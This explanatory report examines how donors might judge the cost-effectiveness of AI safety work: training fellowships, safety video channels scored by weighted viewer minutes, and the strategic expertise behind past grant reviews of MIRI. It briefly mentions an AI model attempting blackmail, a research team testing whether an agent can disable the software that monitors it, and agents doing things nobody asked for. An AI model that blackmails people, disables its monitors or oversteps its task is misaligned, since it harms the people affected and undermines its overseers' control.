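The costs assume 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, as the assessment does. Holton and Yagudin settled on a conversion rate of 5% to 10%, which gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per conversion, and they put the middle of that range at $12,000 to $30,000. AI Safety Camp quoted the middle range in its next funding appeal.

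For comparison, Holton and Yagudin estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund pays about $80,000 a year to support an existing researcher. Holton had expected to find that the camp had changed almost nobody's path, and thought the camp was slightly better value than a typical research grant. This evidence is better than a placement rate because someone looked at each career. But Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group of similar people who had not attended, so they had to guess which of the 21 would have published anyway.

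The discussion of the assessment included a rough conversion into CAIS's unit. At $30,000 per researcher, with each working ten years, the camp produces 333 research years per $1 million. The 20% discount reduces the ten years to about 4.5, and if only half the new researchers become scientists, the total drops to 75. That is below the 170 for hiring a scientist directly, but it assumes the researchers work on topics with a relevance of 1, while CAIS's scientist works on one weighted at 10. If camp alumni did the same, the camp's total would be 750.

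### Comparing the last one in with the first one out

A study could replace the guess, and the cleanest design is a lottery, as in the bed-net trials. MATS could fill 80 of its 120 places as usual and draw lots for the other 40 among the next 80 applicants, if mentors thought them about equally good. Eighteen months later, researchers would compare how many winners and losers were working full-time on AI safety.

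To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 60%, the study needs about 80 people in each group, or two cohorts. For a gap between 80% and 70%, it needs about 290 in each, or more than seven cohorts. Most programmes are much smaller than MATS and would have to pool their results.

A cheaper version compares applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it, whom programmes have already turned away. The two groups should be nearly alike, so the programme probably caused any jump in later career outcomes at the cut-off. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They have used it to study selective schools, whose pupils go to university much more often than others, and have generally found no detectable short-run effect on test scores.

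The useful comparison is between the last applicants each MATS mentor took and the first on that mentor's waiting list. About 600 applicants passed MATS's scoring stage in 2026, and mentors then chose among them. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had passed in the usual way on its main research track. Comparing applicants on either side of the passing score would therefore compare two groups of rejected applicants.

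It is unclear how similar those people are. One senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers twice, and the two who turned out strongest had at first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This suggests the ranking near a cut-off is mostly luck. But data on Croatian university admissions suggest that applicants on either side of a threshold can differ more than economists usually assume. Comparing only the closest cases leaves fewer people to study.

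Some rejected applicants also get similar training later. MATS encourages them to reapply and routinely accepts people after several attempts, and others join rival programmes. If a quarter of rejected applicants got equally good training elsewhere, comparing them with accepted applicants would show an effect of 15 percentage points when the true effect was 20. The 15-point estimate is more relevant to a donor deciding whether to fund one programme among many, since the alternatives would exist anyway. A funder deciding whether such programmes should exist at all needs the 20-point figure.

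### Is it worth doing?

The backward-looking version is cheap. Programmes already hold the scores, and public profiles show where most people work. Paying 300 rejected applicants $50 each to complete a survey would cost $15,000. Programmes would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis for reusing their data, and should choose the outcome measure and method in advance so that nobody can pick whichever analysis gives a flattering result. After the audit, ML4Good, which runs short training camps, published its own impact assessment and said it aimed to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

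A lottery is more demanding for the people involved. The best applicant in the pool of 80 could lose, which some people consider unfair at a critical point in a career. Telling applicants the rules beforehand would help. A leader of MATS objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, that every cohort matters if advanced AI is only a few years away, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. These are good reasons not to randomise the whole intake, but weaker reasons not to draw lots among applicants the mentors can't choose between, because swapping one for another makes little difference to the mentors. None of these objections applies to the backward-looking study.

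A more serious objection is that both studies cover the wrong people. Someone at ML4Good said that it runs its programme mainly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. Rokkanen (2015) explains in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action* that a cut-off identifies effects only for marginal applicants, and that estimating effects for others requires stronger assumptions. The designer of the proposed study replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so for starting an organisation. The head of Apollo Research says the organisation almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because its founders got to know one another there. One such case could outweigh dozens of placements, and a comparison at the cut-off would not detect it. A funder could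 still use the marginal result to decide whether to pay for 120 places or 100.

Even a perfect study would measure careers, which are only a proxy for lower risk. It would supply the counterfactual factor in the calculation of lives saved per dollar, but the value of the research would still be a matter of judgement. Researchers would need to make such judgements as soon as they defined a success. Three alumni in MATS's 2024 report described their work as AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, and one of those two combined it with alignment. Researchers would have to decide whether to count these alumni as successes, and how much weight to give each compared with a researcher at a safety nonprofit.

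## Quality weights, tested on AI safety videos

A quality weight is a multiplier, set by judgement, that makes unlike units comparable. The Center for AI Safety, for example, counts one professor as ten scientists. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants through Manifund, and Austin Chen applied the same approach to YouTube channels in September 2025. They presented *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) as early work on a "GiveWell for AI Safety", and Abramovitch hoped to extend it to training programmes, lobbying and research.

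They started with videos because the data were easy to get. YouTube publishes view counts and anyone can watch the videos, whereas much policy work happens in private and judging technical research takes training. But the easy data cover a small part of the field, so an evaluator who relies on them gets detailed figures for small budgets and none for large ones. Rational Animations had spent $4.4 million in total, more than all the other channels in the study combined. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the think tank whose influence Sempere could not judge was more than twelve times as large.

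### One channel from start to finish

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing by the cost gives weighted minutes per dollar. Creators supplied some of the viewing data, and for the rest Abramovitch assumed that people watch 33% of a video. The three weights are judgements:

| Weight | Usual range | What counts as 1 |
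|---|---|---|
| Qa, importance of the audience | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 | A person picked at random from the whole world |
| Qf, how well an important message gets across | 0.01 to 10 | The average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber |
| Qm, fit with the evaluator's values | −1 to 1 | The message the evaluator most wants to spread |

Abramovitch set the weights after watching many of the videos, and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own. Within the usual ranges, Qa times Qf can be anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000, so two people who agree on every view count could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of a million.

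For Miles, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. The audience weight was 12 and the other two weights were each 1, so the score was about 379 weighted minutes per dollar.

The 12 came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at a shared workspace and a weekly social in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Average income gave a rough cross-check, since Americans earn about seven times the world average and Miles's viewers are unusually technical. But a poll of people already close to the field measures whom they remember rather than what a typical viewer is like. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos himself, pointed out that Miles had started first. Using the poll this way also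 counts career changes that resulted from the videos as a feature of the audience.

Miles then corrected the data. The grants came to about $300,000, and the channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes. Miles's appearances on Computerphile, a larger computer science channel, added an estimated 97.3 million. Those figures raise the score to about 5,700. Chen replied that the original $1 million cost included Miles's unpaid years, valued at about $100,000 a year for a decade. With that cost and the corrected minutes, the score is about 1,700. The $300,000 leaves out whatever Computerphile spent but includes some grant money that went to Miles's other projects.

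### What the same dollar buys in adverts

Good channels, by Abramovitch's estimate, produce 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. He compared this with three ways of buying attention directly:

| Use of a dollar | Minutes | Weights applied |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channel | 150–300 | All three |
| Super Bowl advert | 24 | 3 for a mostly American audience |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 | None |
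| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 8 | None |

The channels look about twenty to forty times as good as promotion on YouTube, but much of that gap comes from the weights. Before weighting, Miles's channel produced 32 minutes per dollar, four times as many as promotion. If a donor paid to show Miles's videos to Americans and gave those viewers a weight of 7 for their income, promotion would score about 58. Some gap should remain because, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in the discussion, people who choose a video are more interested than people who sit through an advert. The advert figures also leave out the cost of making the video.

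Chen thought that starting the audience scale from a random person had probably inflated the scores, since nearly everyone who watches YouTube has more money and free time than a random person. Chen was more confident in the ranking of channels than in the value of one weighted minute.

### How 18 became 389

The strongest objection to the results came from Trazzi, whose question about an AI safety GiveWell had started the EA Forum discussion that month. Trazzi had been posting short clips on TikTok, mostly from other people's interviews. *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* gives examples, including Tristan Harris on an AI model's attempts at blackmail and Ilya Sutskever on AI doing all human jobs. Abramovitch's spreadsheet gave the clips 18 minutes per dollar, while Trazzi's figure was 389.

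Trazzi described both numbers as quality-adjusted, but they match only the unweighted minutes. One of the two reasons they differ is that Abramovitch estimated the watch time from view counts, which Trazzi had sent, and the average length of a clip. The 18 corresponds to about 430,000 minutes in total and the 389 to about 3.1 million. Trazzi had offered to help and asked for a delay before publication. Chen answered that waiting for everybody would hold up the work for too long, since Chen and Abramovitch together were putting in about a quarter of a full-time job.

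The rest is unpaid time. Trazzi counted four weeks of funded work at $2,000 a week, or $8,000. Abramovitch had counted $24,000, and later argued for $26,000 because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks. Abramovitch had counted unpaid work as a cost for every creator, since otherwise people could improve their scores by not paying themselves. This seems right for a donor, who will have to pay the salary if the work continues. Trazzi accepted the $26,000.

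Abramovitch also gave the clips a combined quality weight of about 0.1. Trazzi argued for weights of 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for message, which multiply to about 1.

| Version | Viewer minutes | Cost | Raw minutes per dollar | With a weight of 0.1 | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's original | 430,000 | $24,000 | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |
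| Trazzi's full count, Abramovitch's cost | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Using the best data and the full cost, the clips score either 16, which is below a Super Bowl advert, or 160, which puts them among the good channels, and further accounting cannot settle which score is right.

Argument can still narrow the gap. Abramovitch thought that clips of other people's podcasts convey a message badly and that short videos reach a lower-quality audience. Trazzi replied that most of the viewing came from clips more than a minute long, and that 88% of viewers were over 25. But Trazzi had also halved his original fidelity weight of 0.9 after Nanda objected that people scrolling through TikTok hardly engage, and after seeing that Abramovitch had given a serious podcast only 0.5.

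Weights can also be inconsistent with one another. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, a twelfth of the weight he gave *Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast that had republished one of Trazzi's interviews. The two audiences may differ, but the same interview can't convey its message much better on one channel than on the other. Nanda also thought 0.2 was unreasonable, and Trazzi proposed 2.7.

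Another accounting question is whether to subtract revenue from costs. *Cognitive Revolution* cost about $750,000 over two years, including its host's time, and earned about $500,000. Abramovitch subtracted the earnings, which triples the podcast's score. By this method, a show that covered all its costs would have an infinite score, even though it might not need a donor.

### Two minutes or an hour

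Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The formula scores the hour-long video higher, at 240 million minutes to 200 million. Kaufman argued that short videos therefore scored low because of the unit the study chose. Abramovitch was unsure about Kaufman's example but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching the hour-long video to 100 million watching the short one. He thought value rises a little more slowly than minutes, and asked when anyone had last acted on a one-minute video.

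Michael Dickens redid the ranking by views per dollar. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and Miles's channel got 7. When Dickens combined views and minutes, AI in Context, a channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, came first and Trazzi's clips came fifth. Doom Debates came last in every ranking, so a few results stay the same whichever unit is used.

Advertisers' prices offer an outside check on these weights. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, earned about $4 per thousand views on a ten-minute video and $7 on a forty-minute one. The longer video earned less than twice as much per view despite being four times the length, which supports Kaufman. Spartz also said that views of short-form videos sell for 10 to 100 times less, which supports Abramovitch's low opinion of them. But advertisers pay to reach likely customers, who may never think about AI again.

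### The next video

The study calculated average cost-effectiveness, though Abramovitch acknowledged that donors need the marginal figure. The two soon differed widely for AI in Context. Its score was based on a single film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and its staff warned that the next one would probably do less well. Including staff time, that film cost about $160,000 and had drawn 1.4 million hours of viewing by the end of 2025, or 525 minutes per dollar. The next film, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost $174,000 and drew 419,000 hours, or about 145 minutes per dollar. It was still a success, and 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reported over three million views. But a donor who had relied on the earlier average would have overestimated its viewing time per dollar more than threefold.

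Dickens had suggested adjusting for this by giving less credence to a channel with one hit than to one with a long record. The host of Doom Debates wanted the opposite correction, since young channels spend money now on an audience they may win later. Abramovitch refused to include growth forecasts because every creator would argue for a generous one.

Averages from established channels can also mislead because they leave out people who tried and gave up, so newcomers may well do worse on average. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, cited a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar when it advertised a programme for twenty new creators in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*. Chen, introducing the study in Manifund's newsletter, had said that Manifund might run such a programme, and later co-founded the Frame Fellowship. It chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for its first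 cohort in early 2026, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Their results would give a donor better evidence about funding new creators than Miles's ten-year record can.

### What viewers did afterwards

One commenter compared viewer minutes to the number of bed nets distributed, but nobody has measured what an hour of AI safety video does. 80,000 Hours has guessed that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. For its job board, by contrast, it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements.

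Trazzi proposed counting actions instead of minutes, by multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. The channel Siliconversations made a video urging people to email their representatives through a tool built by ControlAI, a campaign group. The video led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but, according to Trazzi, far fewer emails. The smaller channel did better by this measure, though Trazzi warned that it would miss career changes, which take years.

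*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* credits more than 10,000 emails from people on ControlAI's British mailing list with persuading roughly 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign the group's campaign statement, or 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature. If emails from viewers worked as well, Siliconversations would have needed 40,000 to 80,000 views per signature. This figure is rough because mailing list members are not typical viewers and not every viewer is British, but it is based on counts of things that happened.

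Changes in belief are harder to measure than email. The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, surveyed readers and found that on average 22% lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Its founder used circulation figures to estimate that the articles had changed 1.8 million minds. This implies about 8 million readers, a figure the founder admitted may be too high. Survey participants also probably read more carefully than ordinary newspaper readers.

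A Berkeley student asked for $14,800 on Manifund to test the weights. Eight groups of ten people would watch AI safety videos, and the student would record how well participants understood the videos and whether they followed up. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments, and four experts would check the scoring rules. Eighty people in Berkeley could not represent YouTube's audience, but the project would cost less than a tenth of one AI in Context film.

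Counting careers would make the videos comparable with the training programmes. Abramovitch's poll found three people who credited Miles. If the whole field had 30 such people, and none would have entered it otherwise, the $1 million cost would come to about $33,000 per person, close to the top of the middle range for AI Safety Camp. With 300 people, it would be about $3,300 each. A survey asking people in AI safety jobs how they first heard of the subject could narrow this range, though it would have the same weakness as the MATS surveys.

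Better data on viewers would replace much of the guesswork in Qa and Qf, but would not help with Qm, which depends on what the evaluator thinks people should hear. In Abramovitch's example, someone who most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers might give a weight of 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development. Someone who thinks a pause would put less careful developers in the lead would give the video a negative weight, and the 2,000 emails to politicians would then count as harm.

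## Strategy expertise: what an evaluator has to know

An evaluator needs a view on whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely to decide whether 2,000 emails to politicians do good or harm. Forming such views well takes strategy expertise, the ability to judge which routes to lower AI risk matter, in what order, and whether a given result helps or harms. A leader of MATS said in reply to the 2026 audit of training programmes that a GiveWell for AI safety would probably have to hire people with this expertise, and that experience in data science and impact analysis would not be enough.

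Hazell (2026), who recommended AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, describes what a grantmaker has to know in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Hazell had to decide which threats were most important and which parts of the problem to tackle first. Hazell also had to find out who was working on what, what was holding them back, and which gaps nobody was filling. These views came from reading, from talking to researchers, founders and other funders, and from "occasionally just sitting with a hard question for a while".

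### One grant, four judges

People easily confuse strategy expertise with technical skill in AI, skill in measuring impact, or experience running grant programmes. Suppose two teams apply for a funder's $1 million. Team A trains AI agents to make fewer mistakes on long office tasks. It has cut errors by 40% in a careful experiment and delivered its last two projects on time. Team B tests whether an agent can disable the software that monitors it. It has one startling early result that nobody has checked, and it has never managed a grant.

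| Who decides alone | What they check | Choice | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Whether the method works | Team A | Never asks who else would develop it |
| Impact evaluator | Measured effect per dollar, against a comparison group | Team A | Measures office errors, which may have little to do with catastrophe |
| Experienced grant officer | Budget, staff and past delivery | Team A | Learns that the team will do the work, but not whether it is worth doing |
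| AI safety strategist | Which failures matter and who is already working on them | Team B | Pays the full $1 million for a result that came from a bug |

The strategist decides against funding Team A because companies that sell agents lose customers when the agents make mistakes, so they will pay for this research themselves. A good impact evaluator would also ask what would happen without the grant, but could not answer without knowing what AI companies plan to build. The best decision uses all four skills. The funder gives Team B $100,000 to repeat its experiment while an engineer checks the code, and pays the rest of the grant only if the result holds up.

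### Why proxies might need a strategist

The case for hiring strategists rests on three claims:

1. A proxy tells a donor about risk only with the help of a causal model, an account of how the thing measured leads to a lower chance of catastrophe.
2. Informed people disagree about these models.
3. Judging the models takes broad, up-to-date knowledge of the threats, the people working on them and the gaps in their work.

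The MATS leader's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. It makes models both better behaved and easier to sell, and people in the field seriously disagree about whether it has been good or bad for safety. An evaluator who counted papers on it would not know whether to treat them as a benefit or a harm.

Some comparisons need no causal model, though. When two fellowships send similar people into similar jobs, the guess about what a new researcher is worth is the same for both and cancels out, just as the number of lives at stake does between two AI safety projects. An evaluator with no opinions about AI could find out which fellowship adds more researchers per dollar. Strategy expertise becomes necessary when a donor compares a fellowship with a video channel, or when one of the projects might do harm.

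### How much the specialists disagree

Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he explains why the funder found it hard to choose what to support. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, or might leave less time to prepare safeguards.

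Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty", because nobody knows whether the effect is positive or negative. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. It produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If the grant also had a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to 10 units and the cost per unit would rise to $100,000. A funder who sets a minimum return per dollar would often have to reject such a grant.

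In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and had found "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. The veterans disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would lower the risk. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more veterans and so more opinions. When a reader suggested making governments better informed about AI, he replied that people disagreed about that too, although some objectors thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

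Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to study these disagreements more systematically. The resulting *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 answered. They rated how they would feel about funding each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than lowering AI risk but broader than a single project. They also described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely and estimated the risk of catastrophe. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who ran the survey, put the ratings in a separate folder with rules about sharing, and at first readers had to request access.

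An evaluator can learn from the 107 answers which goals are contested, but not who is right. One critic argued that the way to find good goals is to reason backwards from the final outcome, and that a survey is no substitute.

Other surveys found much more agreement. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what developers of very advanced AI should do. Overwhelming majorities supported assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders audit models. In another survey, 52 of 53 specialists in AI reliability and security rated at least one research direction as both important and tractable, though not necessarily the same one.

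These results are compatible with Muehlhauser's. Nearly everyone can agree that companies should accept audits and still disagree about whether the next $1 million should go to campaigning for an audit law, developing better tests or training auditors. But the agreement makes some evaluations easier. If a project's stated aim is to get companies to accept audits, the evaluator can take the value of audits as widely accepted and concentrate on whether the project led to any.

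### What it takes to judge

Muehlhauser advised people to study many relevant subjects, discuss them in depth with veterans, and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both, before trying to work out which goals were worth pursuing. He had tried this kind of research himself and was not sure that he or anyone else had made much progress.

The knowledge also goes out of date. Rethink Priorities finished collecting survey answers in the month ChatGPT came out. One of the survey's organisers later warned that its list of goals might seem to have odd omissions, because ChatGPT and later events had opened new policy opportunities.

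But one person does not need to know everything. Muehlhauser suggested that people without the full background could answer narrow questions chosen by someone who had it. An evaluator could similarly measure results and pay strategists to judge their value. In two early attempts to evaluate the same AI safety organisation, a generalist formed his own strategic views, while a funder brought in specialists.

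### Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute, 2012

GiveWell's readers repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2010 a commenter on GiveWell's blog had warned that the problem did not suit its standard method, and that even defining the right questions would be a huge step forward.

Holden Karnofsky held back from debating the institute's ideas for a long time because he thought others were better qualified. After many conversations with its supporters and critics, Karnofsky (2012) decided that his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings, and published three of them:

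- The institute hoped to build a very powerful AI with provably "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way.
- The institute seemed to ignore the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool, which gives a person information and leaves the action to them. Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that tools were safer, and that people should expect advanced AI to take that form by default.
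- The institute's work assumed a sudden jump to general intelligence. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that its idea of Friendliness would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky also judged the organisation itself, and found too few impressive achievements, too few endorsements from respected people and no clear measures of progress. GiveWell did not recommend it. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to save money in a fund for better opportunities later, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, told him that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing.

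Karnofsky's forecast about tools has held up poorly. Companies now sell AI agents that act for their users, and several of the incidents described earlier happened because agents did things nobody had asked for. His doubts about the institute's theory have held up better, since today's strongest models learn their behaviour from data rather than following goals that somebody has written out and proved safe.

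Karnofsky's view of the subject also changed. By 2016 he was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk one of its main causes, partly because of conversations with the institute's staff. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with the institute's supporters was about how to treat tiny chances of enormous benefits.

### Open Philanthropy on MIRI, 2016

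When Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to MIRI four years later, it set up a much bigger review. MIRI sent five of its best recent results, all mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should behave. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student read the papers, as did four of the funder's technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. One result was still confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research, and the funder's staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

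*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares 2016) reprints the email that divided up the review work. The outside readers judged whether the results were novel, difficult and well argued, while the advisers judged whether more results like these would reduce AI risk.

Their answers could differ widely for the same paper. One paper described a way for a logical system to check proofs about systems like itself, which MIRI thought could matter if an AI ever had to verify its own successor. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives these verdicts:

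| Reader | Technical quality | Value for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Outside computer scientist | An important milestone that about 20 people in the world had the background to attempt | Not asked |
| First adviser | Did not feel qualified to judge | About as promising as other proposed safety research |
| Second adviser | The most impressive MIRI work the adviser knew of | Less promising than usual, because the problem would probably never arise |

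A funder who had asked only the outside reader would have received a very positive review. The advisers' doubts were about how people would build advanced AI, and checking the proofs would not have settled them.

Open Philanthropy found the work difficult but unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within 20 years. Ten years on, the strongest AI systems are all built with deep learning, so that judgement looks sound.

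Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave something partly because few people were clearly qualified to assess the research. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. He may have understood the research better than the others, or his work with MIRI's researchers may have influenced his view, and a donor can't easily separate the two explanations.

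Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, had predicted the reviews. For the paper on self-checking systems, he gave a 65% chance that outside readers would find it "meh" and a 10% chance that they would call it good. He was wrong about that paper but broadly right about the rest. MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the reviews were weak evidence of whether it had. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 90% of the time without progress and 80% of the time with it, a donor who put the chance of progress at 50% should lower it only to 47% after a bad review.

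After reading the reviews, Soares thought two questions explained most of the disagreement. One was how hard it would be to make a very intelligent AI safe without a deep theory of how it reasons. The other was whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. Both are strategic questions that reviewing more papers would not answer.

The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. The main reason was that one outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of the result that had been confidential in 2016. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers were still sceptical, and Dewey put the chance that this line of research would be very helpful at only about 10%. The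 larger grant was defensible as a bet on a small chance of a large benefit. But because the increase was largely due to one new reviewer, the size of the grant depended heavily on who was available to review the work.

### Twenty hours in 2025

In 2025 Lydia Nottingham tried to find out how much an outsider could learn in a week about the cost-effectiveness of donations to AI safety nonprofits. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes the work, which took about 20 hours. There were more than 50 organisations, too many to evaluate, so Nottingham sorted them by theory of change, the steps by which each one expects to reduce risk from AI.

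"Guarding" organisations try to make sure that companies develop and release AI only when it is safe, for example through audits or campaigns for safety standards. "Robustness" organisations develop the methods that would make AI safe enough to release. A donor might favour guarding because it gains time, or robustness because a change of government could remove the safeguards. Nottingham chose to look at robustness work aimed at superintelligent AI, partly because outsiders find it harder to understand and other funders seemed to neglect it.

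That left 13 organisations, of which six were publicly asking for donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Nottingham had sorted the organisations using information that anyone could find online, but could not rank these six, because that would have meant judging unfinished, often theoretical research against dangers that do not exist yet. Nottingham also wanted to know why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, a similar group, and not these six, but the funder had not published its reasons.

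Nottingham expected that 100 hours would have led to quite different conclusions, but time was probably not the only thing missing. Hazell says a week or so of shallow research into a neglected area could turn up exciting grants at Coefficient Giving. Researchers there start with colleagues who know the field and with access to unpublished information.

### Whether funders lack ordinary skills

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the people who do have strategic knowledge lack a more basic background in grantmaking. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress and closed in 2025 after the main AI safety funders turned it down. That is a reason for Green-Lowe to be critical, but much of the evidence is easy to check. Green-Lowe looked up the career histories of the AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation.

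Green-Lowe had spent five years helping about 30 counties in the western US award money for homelessness services. Judges scored each application against a published list. A programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for raising their incomes. The AI safety funders' rejection letters to the Center for AI Policy contained no scores. Open Philanthropy mentioned doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" without explaining how it had assessed them. Staff at the Long-Term Future Fund give each application a single score from −5 to +5, but have no written list of what earns points.

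Publishing criteria would help applicants and make it harder for a funder to favour the kind of work its staff used to do. Green-Lowe suspects that funders do this, since most of the grantmakers come from research and most of the money for AI governance goes to research. One grantmaker objected that applicants would try to maximise their scores, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings too, and letting funders overrule the total if they explain why.

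The harder problem is setting the points. Everyone who scores a homelessness programme agrees that more apartments are better, but someone scoring AI safety work has to decide how many points a meeting with a senator is worth compared with a research paper, and whether the senator's support for a particular law would help or harm. Green-Lowe argues that if grantmakers can't estimate even roughly how many microdooms a project averts, they should fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which Green-Lowe believes is advocacy. But choosing the category requires the kind of strategic judgement that is in dispute. A rubric can't supply that judgement, though funders using one would have to write it down where others could challenge it.

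On measurement, one commenter on the audit of training programmes said that AI safety groups often claim that something about their field exempts them from the usual rules. Another doubted that people who understand AI safety are good at impact analysis, since few have trained in it. Coefficient Giving's staff choose which grants to make, which is a different job from measuring what a grantee's work has caused, and even GiveWell leaves much of that measurement to specialist researchers. The MATS leader agreed that a capable independent team would do better than a funder's own staff, so the two sides mostly disagreed about how hard it would be to find one.

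Some specialists doubt that more strategic thinking would help. A few of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field already spends too much time on theories of impact.

### Whether anyone can check a strategist's record

Donors need some evidence that strategists are good at strategy before trusting them. Hazell says that Coefficient Giving has a strong record and points to MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains about 100 at a time. But Hazell also says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish.

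A funder that makes enough small bets will pick some winners by luck, so its successes are weak evidence of skill without a list of its failures. Open Philanthropy (2017) is a more balanced record. It compares the results of the funder's $1,186,000 contribution to a round of AI safety research grants with what the funder had expected, and lists the lessons. The organisation that ran the round reviewed the page before publication. One such review can't show whether the funder chooses well in general, and the forecasts its staff have scored mostly concern whether grantees will do what they promised.

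Strategists sometimes make claims about the world that others can test, as Karnofsky did about tools and MIRI's reviewers did about deep learning. But they often state such claims too loosely to be proved wrong. In 2021, for example, Muehlhauser guessed that if there is a critical period for AI decisions this century, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, a guess that will take a long time to check.

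Even a complete list of grants would not be enough to test funders' strategic judgement. MATS counts as a success because it grew and its alumni got jobs in the field, which shows that its early funders could spot an organisation that would grow. Deciding whether those jobs have made a catastrophe less likely takes the same judgement that is being tested.

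## Why so few people are hired to judge AI safety grants

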